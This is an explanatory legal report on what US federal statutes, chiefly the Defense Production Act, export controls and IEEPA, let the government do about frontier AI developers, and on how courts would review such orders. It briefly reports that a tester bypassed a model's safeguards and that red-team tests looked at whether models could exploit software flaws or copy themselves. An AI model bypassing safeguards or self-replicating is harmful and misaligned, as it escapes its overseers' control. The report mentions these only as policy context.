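# What existing US federal law lets the government do about frontier AI, and where it has no authority

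## What does it mean for the government to lack authority over frontier AI?

Frontier AI models are general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest capability yet reached. A few American companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the strongest ones. No federal law puts an agency in charge of these models the way the Food and Drug Administration is in charge of new medicines. The government instead has various powers that Congress wrote for other purposes, such as steering factories in wartime or keeping military technology away from rivals. Lawyers have spent several years asking how far those powers extend. The broadest survey is *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a July 2024 memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organization. It concludes that the existing powers do not add up to a full system of oversight. How far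 they reach in a particular case depends on what the government wants to do, and to which company.

### Requests, orders and executive orders

Legal authority is a power to act that a statute or the Constitution gives to the President or an agency. An official who lacks it can still ask companies to cooperate, and they often do. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, note that the leading developers already voluntarily let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing office in the Commerce Department, evaluate their models. But a company can refuse, or withdraw after agreeing, without breaking the law. Without authority, the government cannot fine that company, win a court order against it or send marshals to its data center.

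The Constitution by itself gives the government little authority over AI developers. It makes the President commander in chief, but in *Youngstown*, the 1952 steel seizure case, the Supreme Court declined to read that role as a general power to command domestic industry. So in practice, the government must look to statutes for authority over an AI developer.

An executive order, which is a written instruction from the President to the executive branch, cannot give an agency a power it lacks. It can direct the agency to use a power it already has, and set the purpose and deadline, which is often how an unused statute becomes a working program. Executive orders are also easy to undo. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act to make developers report on their training runs, their safety tests and their protection of model weights (the numbers learned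 in training that make up a model). President Trump rescinded the order in 2025, which ended the program but left the statute unchanged, so a later President can choose whether to use it again.

### Six functions, four grades and a test case

Most of what a government might need to do about a frontier model falls under six functions.

| Function | What the government would order | Why it might want to |
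|---|---|---|
| Compel reporting | A developer tells an agency what it is training and what it has found | Officials cannot respond to a model they have not heard of |
| Compel testing | A developer submits a model for evaluation before release | Dangerous skills may come to light only when someone looks for them |
| Restrict exports | A developer keeps a model, or a chipmaker its chips, out of foreign hands | Nobody can recall a copy of the weights once it is abroad |
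| Halt training | A developer stops a training run or does not start it | Some dangers may arise inside the company, before any release |
| Secure weights | A developer protects its weights to a set standard | A thief with enough computing power can run the model without the developer's safeguards |
| Take control | A developer puts its models, staff or data centers under government direction | The company may be unable or unwilling to handle an emergency |

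Anthropic's Mythos model is a concrete example of the worry behind the second row. In 2026 Anthropic limited access to selected private organizations and the federal government because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Ball and Frazier report that the UK's AI Security Institute found Mythos able, with some reliability, to carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take people 20 hours. They also say that developers understand what a model can do weeks or months before the people who must defend against it can prepare.

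Legal support for a function comes in four grades. It is *clear* where settled law backs the function, as with the licenses the government already requires for exporting advanced chips to China. It is *contested* where the text could support the function but courts may disagree. For example, LawAI's memorandum suggests that the government might use the Defense Production Act to allocate scarce chips only to companies that meet its safety requirements. The Act's wording allows this reading, but no President has tried it. Support is *indirect* where the government can impose a requirement only as a condition of something the developer wants, such as a grant or a contract. The grade is *none* where no plausible statute supports the function.

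These grades rate the legal basis for each authority, not how likely the government is to use it. A clear authority can go unused for decades. A President can also use a contested one before the courts have ruled on it, and the company may have complied by the time they do.

Whether the government has authority over a frontier AI developer depends as much on the company as on the statute. Suppose a developer has American owners, American staff and data centers in the United States, holds no federal contracts, and keeps its model in-house. Each of these facts removes a basis for applying some federal law. American ownership matters because some powers reach only foreign investors or foreign interests in a transaction. Staff nationality matters because export rules can treat showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. Without federal contracts, the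 developer has no contract terms to obey, and because it has nothing on sale, there is very little that consumer protection law can cover.

This imagined developer is a test case for the hardest question, which is what the government can do to a purely domestic company only because its model is dangerous. Real developers rarely fit this description, because they sell abroad, hire foreign researchers and seek federal customers. But a real company could move closer to it, for instance by turning down federal work.

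### How the main powers are built

The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) comes up more often in this debate than any other statute. Congress passed it for the Korean War and has since widened its definition of "national defense" several times. Presidents have used it for missiles, baby formula and Covid vaccines, and in April 2026 President Trump invoked it for natural gas pipelines and storage. Four of its seven original titles have lapsed, and the remaining three do different things.

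Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the President require a company to accept a government contract and put it ahead of other customers' orders. The regulations give these contracts one of two ratings, "DO" or "DX". Both take priority over unrated orders, and DX takes priority over DO. Title I also lets the President allocate "materials, services, and facilities". No President has used this power since the end of the Cold War, perhaps because nobody is sure how far it legitimately extends.

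Title III of the DPA lets the government use loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to expand production that the national defense needs. Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for DPA activities since fiscal year 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Title III funding gives the government influence only over companies that want the money.

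Title VII holds everything else, including the definitions and the expiry clause. Four of its sections matter for AI:

- Section 705 lets the President obtain information from companies, by subpoena if necessary.
- Section 707 shields a company from liability for obeying a DPA order.
- Section 708 lets competitors make voluntary agreements, with the President's approval and a defense against antitrust suits.
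- Section 721 is the basis for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for national security risk.

The DPA gives almost all of its powers to the President, but federal agencies exercise most of them. Executive Order 13603 delegates the Title I powers to six agencies and the section 705 power to the Commerce Department, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs industry surveys and the priority rating system. BIS also administers export controls, so if an AI company receives a compulsory federal demand, it may well come from BIS. The President keeps a few decisions. For example, before the government makes purchases or pays subsidies under section 303, the main spending power in Title III, the President must personally determine that the statutory conditions exist.

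Other statutes apply only during a national emergency, and the National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets the procedure for declaring one. The President issues a proclamation, sends it to Congress, publishes it in the Federal Register and names the statutes the administration intends to use. The declaration makes the emergency powers in those statutes available, but the act itself grants no power over companies. The most important of these statutes here is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets the President regulate transactions involving a foreign interest.

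The National Emergencies Act only weakly limits the President's power to declare and prolong emergencies. It does not define an emergency. A declaration lapses after a year unless the President renews it, but renewal requires only a notice, and the emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than four decades later. Congress can end an emergency early by joint resolution, but the President can veto the resolution. The effective limits are therefore mostly those in the particular statute that the declaration activates.

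The government can currently use the Defense Production Act (DPA) without a declared emergency. The DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688) would limit Title I to declared national emergencies, declared natural disasters and public health emergencies. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41-0 in April 2026, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a companion bill.

### When the Defense Production Act expires

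Most of the DPA is temporary, and Congress has recently renewed it for short periods. A six-year extension expired at the end of September 2025, and the temporary provisions lapsed until November, when Congress revived them to January 30, 2026. In December 2025, Congress extended them again to September 30, 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) counts at least 53 reauthorizations since 1950 and mentions one other lapse in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991.

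The current deadline comes from a stopgap spending law, the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027, which moved the DPA's expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). The Senate passed the law 90-6 and the House 370-48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, and the President signed it in the first days of September.

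The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), another proposal before the House in December, would fund federal agencies to March 19, 2027. Extending agency funding does not by itself extend the DPA. The September law needed a separate clause to do that, and any later extension would need one too.

Four DPA provisions have no expiry date: sections 707, 708 and 721, described above, and section 104, which among other things bars wage and price controls under the DPA unless Congress approves them first. If the rest of the act lapsed, CFIUS and the voluntary agreements would remain, but the government would lose priority orders, Title III money and the section 705 power to demand information. Those powers matter most when a developer does not want to cooperate.

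### The published inventories

A 2019 executive order and 2020 guidance from the White House budget office told federal agencies to identify the statutes that let them regulate AI. Only the Department of Health and Human Services seems to have answered in detail. Since then, outside organizations have done most of the work of identifying these statutes.

LawAI's memorandum assesses whether existing law lets the government track and license the hardware for frontier AI, track and license the creation of models, and license their dissemination. It ranks eleven groups of legal authorities by relevance. The DPA, export controls, IEEPA, federal funding conditions and the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection powers are near the top. The emergency provision of the Communications Act of 1934, CFIUS and the Atomic Energy Act rank lower, followed by copyright and antitrust law, and finally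 statutes on biological and chemical weapons.

The list is deliberately overinclusive, covering powers that the government is unlikely to use and some that would face serious legal challenges. The memorandum estimates how likely the government is to use each group of powers, in words rather than percentages. It does not predict how lawsuits would end, since too much would depend on the details, so a high ranking does not mean that a court would uphold the government's action. The three aims also do not directly cover some functions, such as protecting model weights from theft or taking over a company.

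*Taking Further Agency Action on AI* (2024), by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, and Governing for Impact, a regulatory policy group, covers the White House, the Labor and Education departments, and the housing and financial regulators, and makes more than 80 recommendations. One chapter, the Center for American Progress' *The White House*, lists the DPA and IEEPA among the possible tools. The report is a good guide to its main subject, how employers, lenders and landlords use AI, but it leaves out the Commerce Department and the Federal Trade Commission, the two agencies most relevant to frontier developers. It also does not analyze the risk of litigation.

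In May 2026, when the Trump administration was considering a review system for frontier models, Ball and Frazier asked a narrower question, whether the administration could make that review compulsory. Their preliminary shortlist of legal bases was the DPA, IEEPA and the Communications Act. They briefly dismissed the last two because relying on them would require stretched readings that courts would probably reject, and they judged the DPA an unlikely basis as well.

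This mostly doesn't conflict with the LawAI analysis that found the public arguments against Biden's use of the DPA "legally dubious". Biden's order required companies to submit reports, while Ball and Frazier were asking whether the government could demand the model itself. The DPA can authorize one use and not another, so a general verdict on "the DPA and AI" is of little use.

Parts of all three works are now out of date. LawAI wrote that the government was already using the DPA to track the creation of AI, but that ended when Trump rescinded Biden's order. Its prediction that the government would soon find new uses for export controls has held up better. Ball and Frazier left export controls off their shortlist, but the government issued an export order in June 2026, a month after they wrote. The Center for American Progress and Governing for Impact wrote before the Supreme Court overruled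 *Chevron* in June 2024, though they expected the Court to limit or overturn it. *Chevron* required judges to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. An agency that reads an old statute to cover AI now has to persuade a judge that its reading is the best one.

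## What legal limits apply whichever statute the government uses?

A developer can challenge a federal order in court on mostly the same grounds whether the order rests on the Defense Production Act, export controls or an emergency power. It can argue that the statute does not cover the order, that such a large decision needs clearer authorization from Congress, that the order restricts speech, or that officials used an unfair procedure or acted out of spite. A court could strike down the order on any one of these grounds.

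### How courts read an old statute

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2024) overruled *Chevron*, relying on section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 law on how agencies act and how courts review them. Section 706 requires the reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law". The Court took this to mean that judges must find the best reading of a statute themselves, even when the text is ambiguous.

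An agency's view can still persuade a judge, especially if the agency adopted it when the statute was new and has kept to it since. AI orders will rarely have that advantage. For example, the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that in 2016 BIS wrote that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as releasing it. That makes it harder for BIS to claim that controlling access to a running AI model is its settled practice.

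*Loper Bright* also left some deference in place. Courts still review an agency's factual findings and policy choices leniently. Congress can also give officials discretion with words like "appropriate" or "reasonable", and a judge then decides only where that discretion ends and whether the agency reasoned sensibly within it. The DPA, for example, lets the President use the Title I allocation power in any way the President deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense, according to LawAI. If the government gave scarce chips only to developers that met its safety rules, it would have wide discretion over how to distribute them. But a judge would decide, without deferring to the government, whether withholding chips to enforce safety rules counts as "allocating".

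### The major questions doctrine

Under the major questions doctrine, the government needs clear authorization from Congress to use a power of vast economic or political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to read "best system of emission reduction" as letting the EPA force a nationwide shift away from coal. In *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022), it refused to read a workplace safety law as letting OSHA impose a vaccine mandate on 84 million Americans. The wording of each law allowed the government's reading, but the Court rejected it because the power was so large and, in the vaccine case, because the agency had never used the law that way before.

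Allocating chips to enforce AI safety rules would do badly on this test because the government has long left the allocation power unused, and this use would decide which companies can build frontier models. A one-time survey of AI developers would do much better, since BIS has long surveyed industries under the DPA, including the AI sector in 1994, and answering questions is a comparatively small burden on a company. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that an agency would need new legislation to run a licensing system for AI models.

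The Supreme Court has not settled whether the major questions doctrine binds the President directly or whether it applies to national security. The justices split over this in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), which held that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts applied the doctrine to the President and rejected an exception for emergency statutes, but only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of the opinion. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. Justices Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito dissented, and according to an analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, they would not apply the doctrine to foreign affairs or national security at all.

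Even the three justices who relied on the major questions doctrine left open the possibility that it limits the government less in some foreign affairs cases. Roberts rejected a foreign affairs exception for tariffs, a power the Constitution gives to Congress, but did not settle the matter for other powers. *Meltdown in the Major Questions Doctrine*, a California Law Review article, notes that Gorsuch suggested the doctrine may "speak with less force" in foreign affairs. A developer fighting a national security order therefore cannot count on five votes for the doctrine, but it may not need them, because three of the six justices who rejected the tariffs did so without it. The developer's case would probably be strongest against an order that regulates a purely domestic company, because the government could point to little foreign involvement.

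### Code, weights and outputs as speech

The Supreme Court has never decided whether software or the text an AI model produces is speech. The leading cases come from lower courts and concern encryption, which the government once treated as a munition. Daniel Bernstein needed a license to publish his encryption program, Snuffle. A federal district court in 1996 and a Ninth Circuit panel in 1999 ruled that the First Amendment protected his source code, the human-readable form of a program, because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so *Bernstein* is not binding precedent.

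In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that courts should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for restricting it. That qualification has mattered more in practice than the holding itself. Mark and Scher list later cases that the government won, including an indictment for exporting nuclear simulation software and limits on code that helps people make untraceable guns. Judges disagreed about whether the code was speech, but agreed that the government could regulate what the code did.

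Model weights look even less like speech than an encryption program does. Engineers write, read and discuss training code, but nobody uses a model's trillions of parameters to explain an idea to another person. The weights instruct a machine, much like object code (the compiled form of a program), which the *Bernstein* panel did not protect. Mark and Scher therefore expect courts to protect training algorithms but not weights.

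One reply is that this separation of function from expression does not work for a language model, because its function is to produce language. A building's elevator shafts are functional and its facade is expressive, but nobody can point to a part of a model that is purely functional. Another reply is that the First Amendment also protects people's right to receive speech. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh notes that this right covers even the words of foreign propagandists and the dead. Mark and Scher think courts will probably treat a model's outputs as the user's speech, not the model's.

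The argument that weights are functional therefore strongly supports a rule that requires a developer to guard its weights against theft or bars it from sending them abroad. It gives less support to an order that stops the public from using a model, because that order also cuts off outputs that people want to read and publish.

If a court does find that an order blocks speech in advance, it will presume that this "prior restraint" is unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government failed to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a district judge did stop a magazine from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but the case became moot when a newspaper published similar material. Writing in 2025, Mark and Scher expected a ban on publishing AI research to face the Pentagon Papers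 test, and doubted that speculative risks would satisfy it. Evidence such as the UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos would now give the government a more concrete case, at least on cyberattacks.

Courts treat licensing more leniently than an outright ban. A license requirement for speech can survive if it has clear standards, quick decisions and court review, and if the government has to justify each refusal. The government doesn't need to provide all of these safeguards if its rule regulates only matters such as time and place, regardless of content. When a rule targets content, such as instructions for making a bioweapon, the government must show that the rule is narrow and serves a compelling interest. The government can still meet that test, as it did in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Supreme Court upheld a ban on support for terrorist groups that covered even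 training in peaceful conflict resolution, and it didn't require proof that an attack was near.

### Procedure and access to a judge

Before issuing a rule, an agency usually has to publish a proposal and consider public comments, which takes months. The APA exempts rules that involve "a military or foreign affairs function", and the government would probably invoke that exemption for AI. It can also avoid rulemaking by imposing a requirement on a single company. BIS does this with an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that immediately imposes an export license requirement on its recipient. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the Commerce Department has used these letters fairly regularly for chip exports to China.

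Most ordinary court review also does not apply to export controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) exempts nearly everything done under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on rulemaking and judicial review. An earlier export statute had a similar exemption. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies administrative procedure, said it made licensing decisions "final and unreviewable". The National Academies found that under that statute exporters could get a court to review a penalty far more easily than an administrative decision. ECRA likewise makes an exception for civil penalties. A developer's clearest way to get before a judge may therefore be to disobey an order and contest the penalty.

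The exemption also covers section 706, the basis of *Loper Bright*, so the government could argue that judges should still defer to its reading of ECRA. That argument looks weak because the Supreme Court described section 706 as restating a duty that judges have had since *Marbury v. Madison* in 1803.

Courts usually still hear constitutional claims when Congress has barred review under the APA. A company can also claim that an official acted entirely outside the law, but such claims rarely succeed. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected such a claim but ruled for Anthropic on most of the others. The case concerned the government's blacklisting of the company earlier that year. The constitutional tests the judge used would also apply to an order about a model.

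The first limit is due process, which normally requires the government to give a company notice and a chance to respond before taking away its rights, unless the matter is urgent. To decide what procedure is required, courts weigh the company's interest, the risk of a mistake and the burden of a fairer procedure. The government can freeze a suspected terrorist group's money without notice, for instance, because a warning would let the group move it. Urgency could also justify an unannounced order against a developer that was about to publish dangerous model weights. It would be harder to justify such an order for a model that had been on the company's own servers for months. A hearing could have prevented an error in the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. In its risk memo, the Pentagon assumed that Anthropic could alter or disable models already in military use, which the company could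 easily have disproved.

The second test concerned retaliation. The company must show that:

- it engaged in protected speech;
- the government's action would discourage an ordinary person from speaking;
- the speech was a substantial motive for the action.

The government then has to prove that it would have done the same thing anyway, not just that it could have. Anthropic won largely because officials had attacked its public statements in the same posts that announced the punishment. The judge distinguished a 2026 Ninth Circuit case in which the hostile remarks appeared only in accompanying talking points and the order itself had a legitimate security basis. A company would find it much harder to win if officials had said nothing about its politics.

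### Complying before any court rules

The export order of June 2026 shows that these limits may matter little at first. On June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter telling it to deny foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Rozenshtein writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the company could not reliably sort users by nationality and shut off both models for everyone within hours. He called the order's legal basis plausible, while the Harvard Law Review essay called it "novel and uncertain". The legal basis counts as contested on this report's scale.

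Commerce threatened Anthropic with criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). Willful violations of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) carry up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Even if a company's lawyers think the government would probably lose, they may still advise compliance, because executives would face prison if the lawyers were wrong. For orders under the Defense Production Act (DPA), the liability shield in section 707 is a further reason to comply.

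Litigation is also slow compared with an order like this. Anthropic sued over its blacklisting on March 9 and won a preliminary injunction on March 26. That is very fast for a federal court, but those 17 days are about as long as the whole export order lasted. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported that the order ended on June 30, 18 days after the letter.

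Anthropic did not challenge the export order in court, but one of its customers did. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion, a San Jose company, sued after its Canadian developers lost access to the model they worked with. Legion argued that the order went beyond ECRA, but dropped the suit once access returned, according to its law firm, Spencer Fane. The government can often end a case by lifting the restriction being challenged. In *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, 2023), a dispute over files for 3-D printed guns, the government argued that the claims were moot because the department no longer regulated the files' export. When a case ends this way, no court decides whether the order was lawful, and officials can try the same thing again.

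### Should judges defer in an emergency?

Courts have the strongest reasons to defer to the government in the first days. Officials may have classified evidence that they cannot quickly put before a judge, and if a judge wrongly lets a developer release its weights, no later ruling can undo the release. Congress also exempted export controls from the APA, which is some evidence that it wants speed here. Kavanaugh argues that Congress often means to give the President wide latitude in national security, and in *Humanitarian Law Project* the Supreme Court accepted a restriction aimed at preventing future harm.

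But Justice Jackson wrote in the steel seizure case that "emergency powers tend to kindle emergencies", and Roberts repeated this in 2026. Officials can also be wrong about the facts or have other motives. In June, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks said a tester had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that made a cyberweapon operable. Anthropic said the tester had found a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Just Security noted that the government had not explained its concern or why it singled out one company. Londono (2026) warns in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits.

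Secrecy and urgency are good reasons to trust officials for a few weeks about how dangerous a model is, but much weaker reasons to trust them about what "export" or "allocate" means, which a judge can work out from public texts. A judge can also consider whether officials' actions match their claims. In the blacklisting case, the judge accepted that the government deserves deference on national security but did not believe that it saw Anthropic as a saboteur, partly because the Pentagon was still trying to sign a contract with the company.

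## Can the government make developers report what they are building?

In January 2024 the Commerce Department used section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA) to order AI developers to answer questions about their models. Lawyers disagree mainly about which questions officials can ask under section 705 and whether they can keep asking them indefinitely.

### What section 705 allows

Section 705 of the DPA lets the President obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The President can require a company to file reports and keep records, can inspect its books, premises and property, and can take sworn testimony from its staff. The information has to be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion," to enforcing or administering the Act. In 2003 Congress added that the President can use this power to study whether American industry can support the national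 defense.

Before the government uses this power, an official must define the inquiry's scope and purpose, and the government must make sure that no federal agency already has adequate data.

If a company ignores a subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court to enforce it, and defying the court's order is contempt. Willful refusal is also a crime under section 705, punishable by up to a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company that spends billions on data centers, so executives would worry more about prison and contempt. Section 705 also protects companies' confidential answers by setting the same maximum penalties for officials who willfully disclose them without authorization.

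The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has mostly used this power for one-off surveys of particular industries. It usually asks about matters such as employment, supply chains, finances and research spending, often because the Pentagon or another agency wants the information. In November 2026, for example, Newsroom America carried an announcement that BIS and the Pentagon would survey about 500 manufacturing organizations to find out what was holding back 3-D printing in the defense industry.

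Section 705 is due to expire on December 11, 2026. Under its own wording, the power lasts for two years after the DPA ends, but the DPA's expiry clause also covers section 705, so a company could dispute a demand it received after a lapse. The government might then use a nearly identical provision in military law, the U.S. Code's *Data collection authority of President*. That power is tied to administering certain chapters of military law rather than the DPA, so officials would have to connect their questions to those chapters.

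### The Biden reporting program

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 directed the Commerce Department to collect information about "dual-use foundation models" from companies that were developing them or showed an intent to do so. The order defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health.

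These companies had to describe their training activities and how they protected the training process from attack. They also had to state who owned and held the model weights, how they guarded them, and how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities. Anyone who acquired or held a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. (A separate part of the order used an emergency statute, IEEPA, to make cloud companies check their foreign customers.)

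BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified on January 26, 2024. In September it proposed a rule that would have turned this single survey into a permanent system. According to the text on GovInfo, the federal government's document site, a company would have had to notify BIS every quarter if it was doing either of the following or planned to within six months:

- training a model with more than 10²⁶ computational operations;
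- acquiring or developing a cluster with a theoretical peak of more than 10²⁰ operations per second and network links faster than 300 gigabits per second.

A cluster at this threshold, running at its theoretical peak, would perform 10²⁶ operations in just under 12 days. Real clusters run more slowly, but BIS would still have learned about nearly any company whose hardware could cross the training threshold in a few weeks or months, even if the company had not yet planned a training run.

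After each notification, BIS would have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-ups. The questions would have had to cover the subjects in Biden's order but could have gone beyond them. BIS was particularly interested in whether red-team tests had shown that a model could help someone make biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself. A company that no longer had anything to report would have had to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters.

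BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time. It put their combined burden at 5,000 hours a year, roughly the work of two or three full-time employees.

The developers raised no fundamental objection to BIS's proposed reporting rule. *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024) reports that Anthropic asked to report twice a year instead of quarterly, to have more time to respond, and to have its submissions handled securely. OpenAI wanted BIS to request only standardized information relevant to national security. Both companies had already promised to share similar information voluntarily, which may explain why they did not oppose the rule.

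The proposed rule seems to have stalled after President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, describes the rule as never finalized in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), although that entry relies on a copy from November 2024. The rule is also missing from the Commerce Department's entries in the *Regulatory Reform Report*, which lists actions that federal agencies completed in fiscal year 2025. BIS had cited the revoked order as part of its authority, so a later administration would need a new order, and probably a new proposal, to create the same system.

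### Is the DPA only about production?

Critics of Biden's order said the Defense Production Act (DPA) is about production, not restriction. In *Executive Orders on AI*, a policy brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, Mehra (2025) develops this into a legal argument. Section 705 covers only information that helps the President administer the DPA, so its reach depends on what the DPA is for. Mehra thinks the act is meant to ensure the country has the goods it needs for its defense, and points to its past use for goods such as ventilators and rare earth minerals. AI, by contrast, is not in short supply. Biden's order also addressed fraud, discrimination and displaced workers, and Mehra suspects the reports would mostly have helped officials design future AI regulation.

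Mehra is right that the government can't use section 705 to study whatever interests it. If BIS asked developers how their models affect hiring, it would have trouble connecting the answers to the DPA. But Biden's remarks about fraud and discrimination come from the order's general introduction, not from the section on reporting. In the proposed rule, BIS gave reasons much closer to defense. It said makers of military equipment and cybersecurity software were starting to build AI models into their products, so the government needed to know which American companies could supply the models, whether the models were reliable, and whether an enemy could tamper with them. BIS also wanted to know what weapons the models might help an adversary develop.

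The DPA's definition of "national defense" is broad enough for most of this. It includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, which can be "physical or cyber-based". Bullock, who works at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), says that Presidents of both parties have used the DPA for purposes with little connection to military production, such as getting natural gas to California during the energy crisis of 2000–2001. Bullock's other example, blocking Chinese purchases of American chip companies, is weaker evidence because a separate section of the act covers foreign investment.

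"Restriction" is also an odd word for a reporting requirement, since a company that answers the questions can keep training and selling its models. The complaint would be stronger against an order under Title I, the part of the DPA that lets the government direct a company's work. When the Pentagon threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic in February 2026, Lawfare called the apparent move from information-gathering to Title I "an enormous escalation".

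Mehra accepts that a President could probably use the DPA to make AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities as a defense against foreign adversaries. Such an order would have to address specific threats and connect each demand to a concrete defense need. The government could still ask about cyberattacks and stolen weights, which are among the things it most wants to know about. Ball and Frazier read the power more narrowly, as a way to find weak points in supply chains that matter for war and similar emergencies. On their reading, BIS could safely ask how many chips a developer has, but would have a weaker legal basis for asking what the model did in a red-team test.

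### Can the reporting go on indefinitely?

Even LawAI, which thinks the production argument is legally dubious, calls the plan for ongoing reporting unusual. Earlier surveys recorded the state of an industry at a single point in time, and BIS then wrote up the results. The proposed rule had no end date, and BIS could have changed its questions as models improved.

Even ordinary surveys under section 705 have caused some unease. When President George H. W. Bush signed a renewal of the DPA in 1992, he objected that collecting industrial data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners and workers. His remark has no legal force, and Congress did not share his concern. The same law raised the maximum fine for refusing to answer from $1,000 to $10,000, and in 2003 Congress expressly approved industry studies.

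Bullock argues that nothing in the DPA prevents a continuous survey. The text of section 705 supports this. It lets the President issue regulations that require companies to keep records as well as file reports, and regulations normally create lasting duties. Under the 2003 amendment, the power also "includes" industry studies, so it is probably not limited to them.

A developer's best argument might instead be that an official must define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before it begins. BIS could easily do that for a survey about weight security, but it would be harder for a permanent program with an open-ended list of questions. BIS could largely avoid the problem by issuing a new survey each year, with a new statement of purpose and a fixed set of questions. It would still get much the same information, and it would be using section 705 as it always has.

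### FTC studies and cyber incident reports

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and antitrust law, can also order companies to answer questions for an industry study without accusing them of anything. This power comes from section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, and LawAI notes that the answers can include confidential business information. Section 6(b) has no expiry date and expressly allows annual reports, so a recurring requirement would have a stronger legal basis than under the DPA.

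The Supreme Court has read this power broadly. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), it held that an agency can demand reports if the inquiry is within its authority, the demand is not too vague and the information is reasonably relevant. The FTC used section 6(b) in January 2024 to order Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about their AI investments and partnerships, and again in September 2025 to question seven companies about AI chatbots that act as companions.

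Those studies concerned competition and consumers, the FTC's usual concerns. LawAI saw little sign in 2024 that the FTC wanted a broader role in AI safety, and the agency has no particular expertise in weapons or cyberwarfare. The government could therefore use Section 6(b) to learn a good deal about a developer's finances, computing deals and business practices, but the FTC would find it harder to justify asking whether an unreleased model could help build a bioweapon.

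Federal law on cyber incidents might require a developer to report a theft of its weights. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to require companies in critical infrastructure sectors to report major incidents to it within 72 hours. The duty depends on a final rule, and CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for issuing one. Under the rule CISA proposed in 2024, a large company selling AI services would probably count as part of the information technology sector, but a developer that sold nothing could argue that it belonged to no sector. The Securities and Exchange Commission also requires publicly traded companies to disclose material cyber incidents to investors.

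None of these rules would require a company to report that its own model had behaved dangerously in a test, because no break-in has occurred. Laws in California, New York and Illinois cover some AI safety incidents, but they do not give federal agencies the power to ask their own questions.

A different cyber law, which Congress passed in 2015, protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about threats, but does not require them to share it. This protection also expires on December 11, 2026, and banks and utilities want it extended through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

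### Applying section 705 to a purely domestic developer

Section 705 reaches even the test-case developer, because it applies to any person and does not require a foreign connection, a federal contract or a sale. Under the 2024 proposal, a training run would have triggered reporting even if the company never planned to let anyone else use the model.

The government therefore has clear authority to make a developer answer a one-time survey about its capabilities, security and importance to the national defense. Its authority to run a permanent reporting system with open-ended questions is contested, although it would have a good chance of winning in court. Questions with no plausible link to defense would be much harder to justify.

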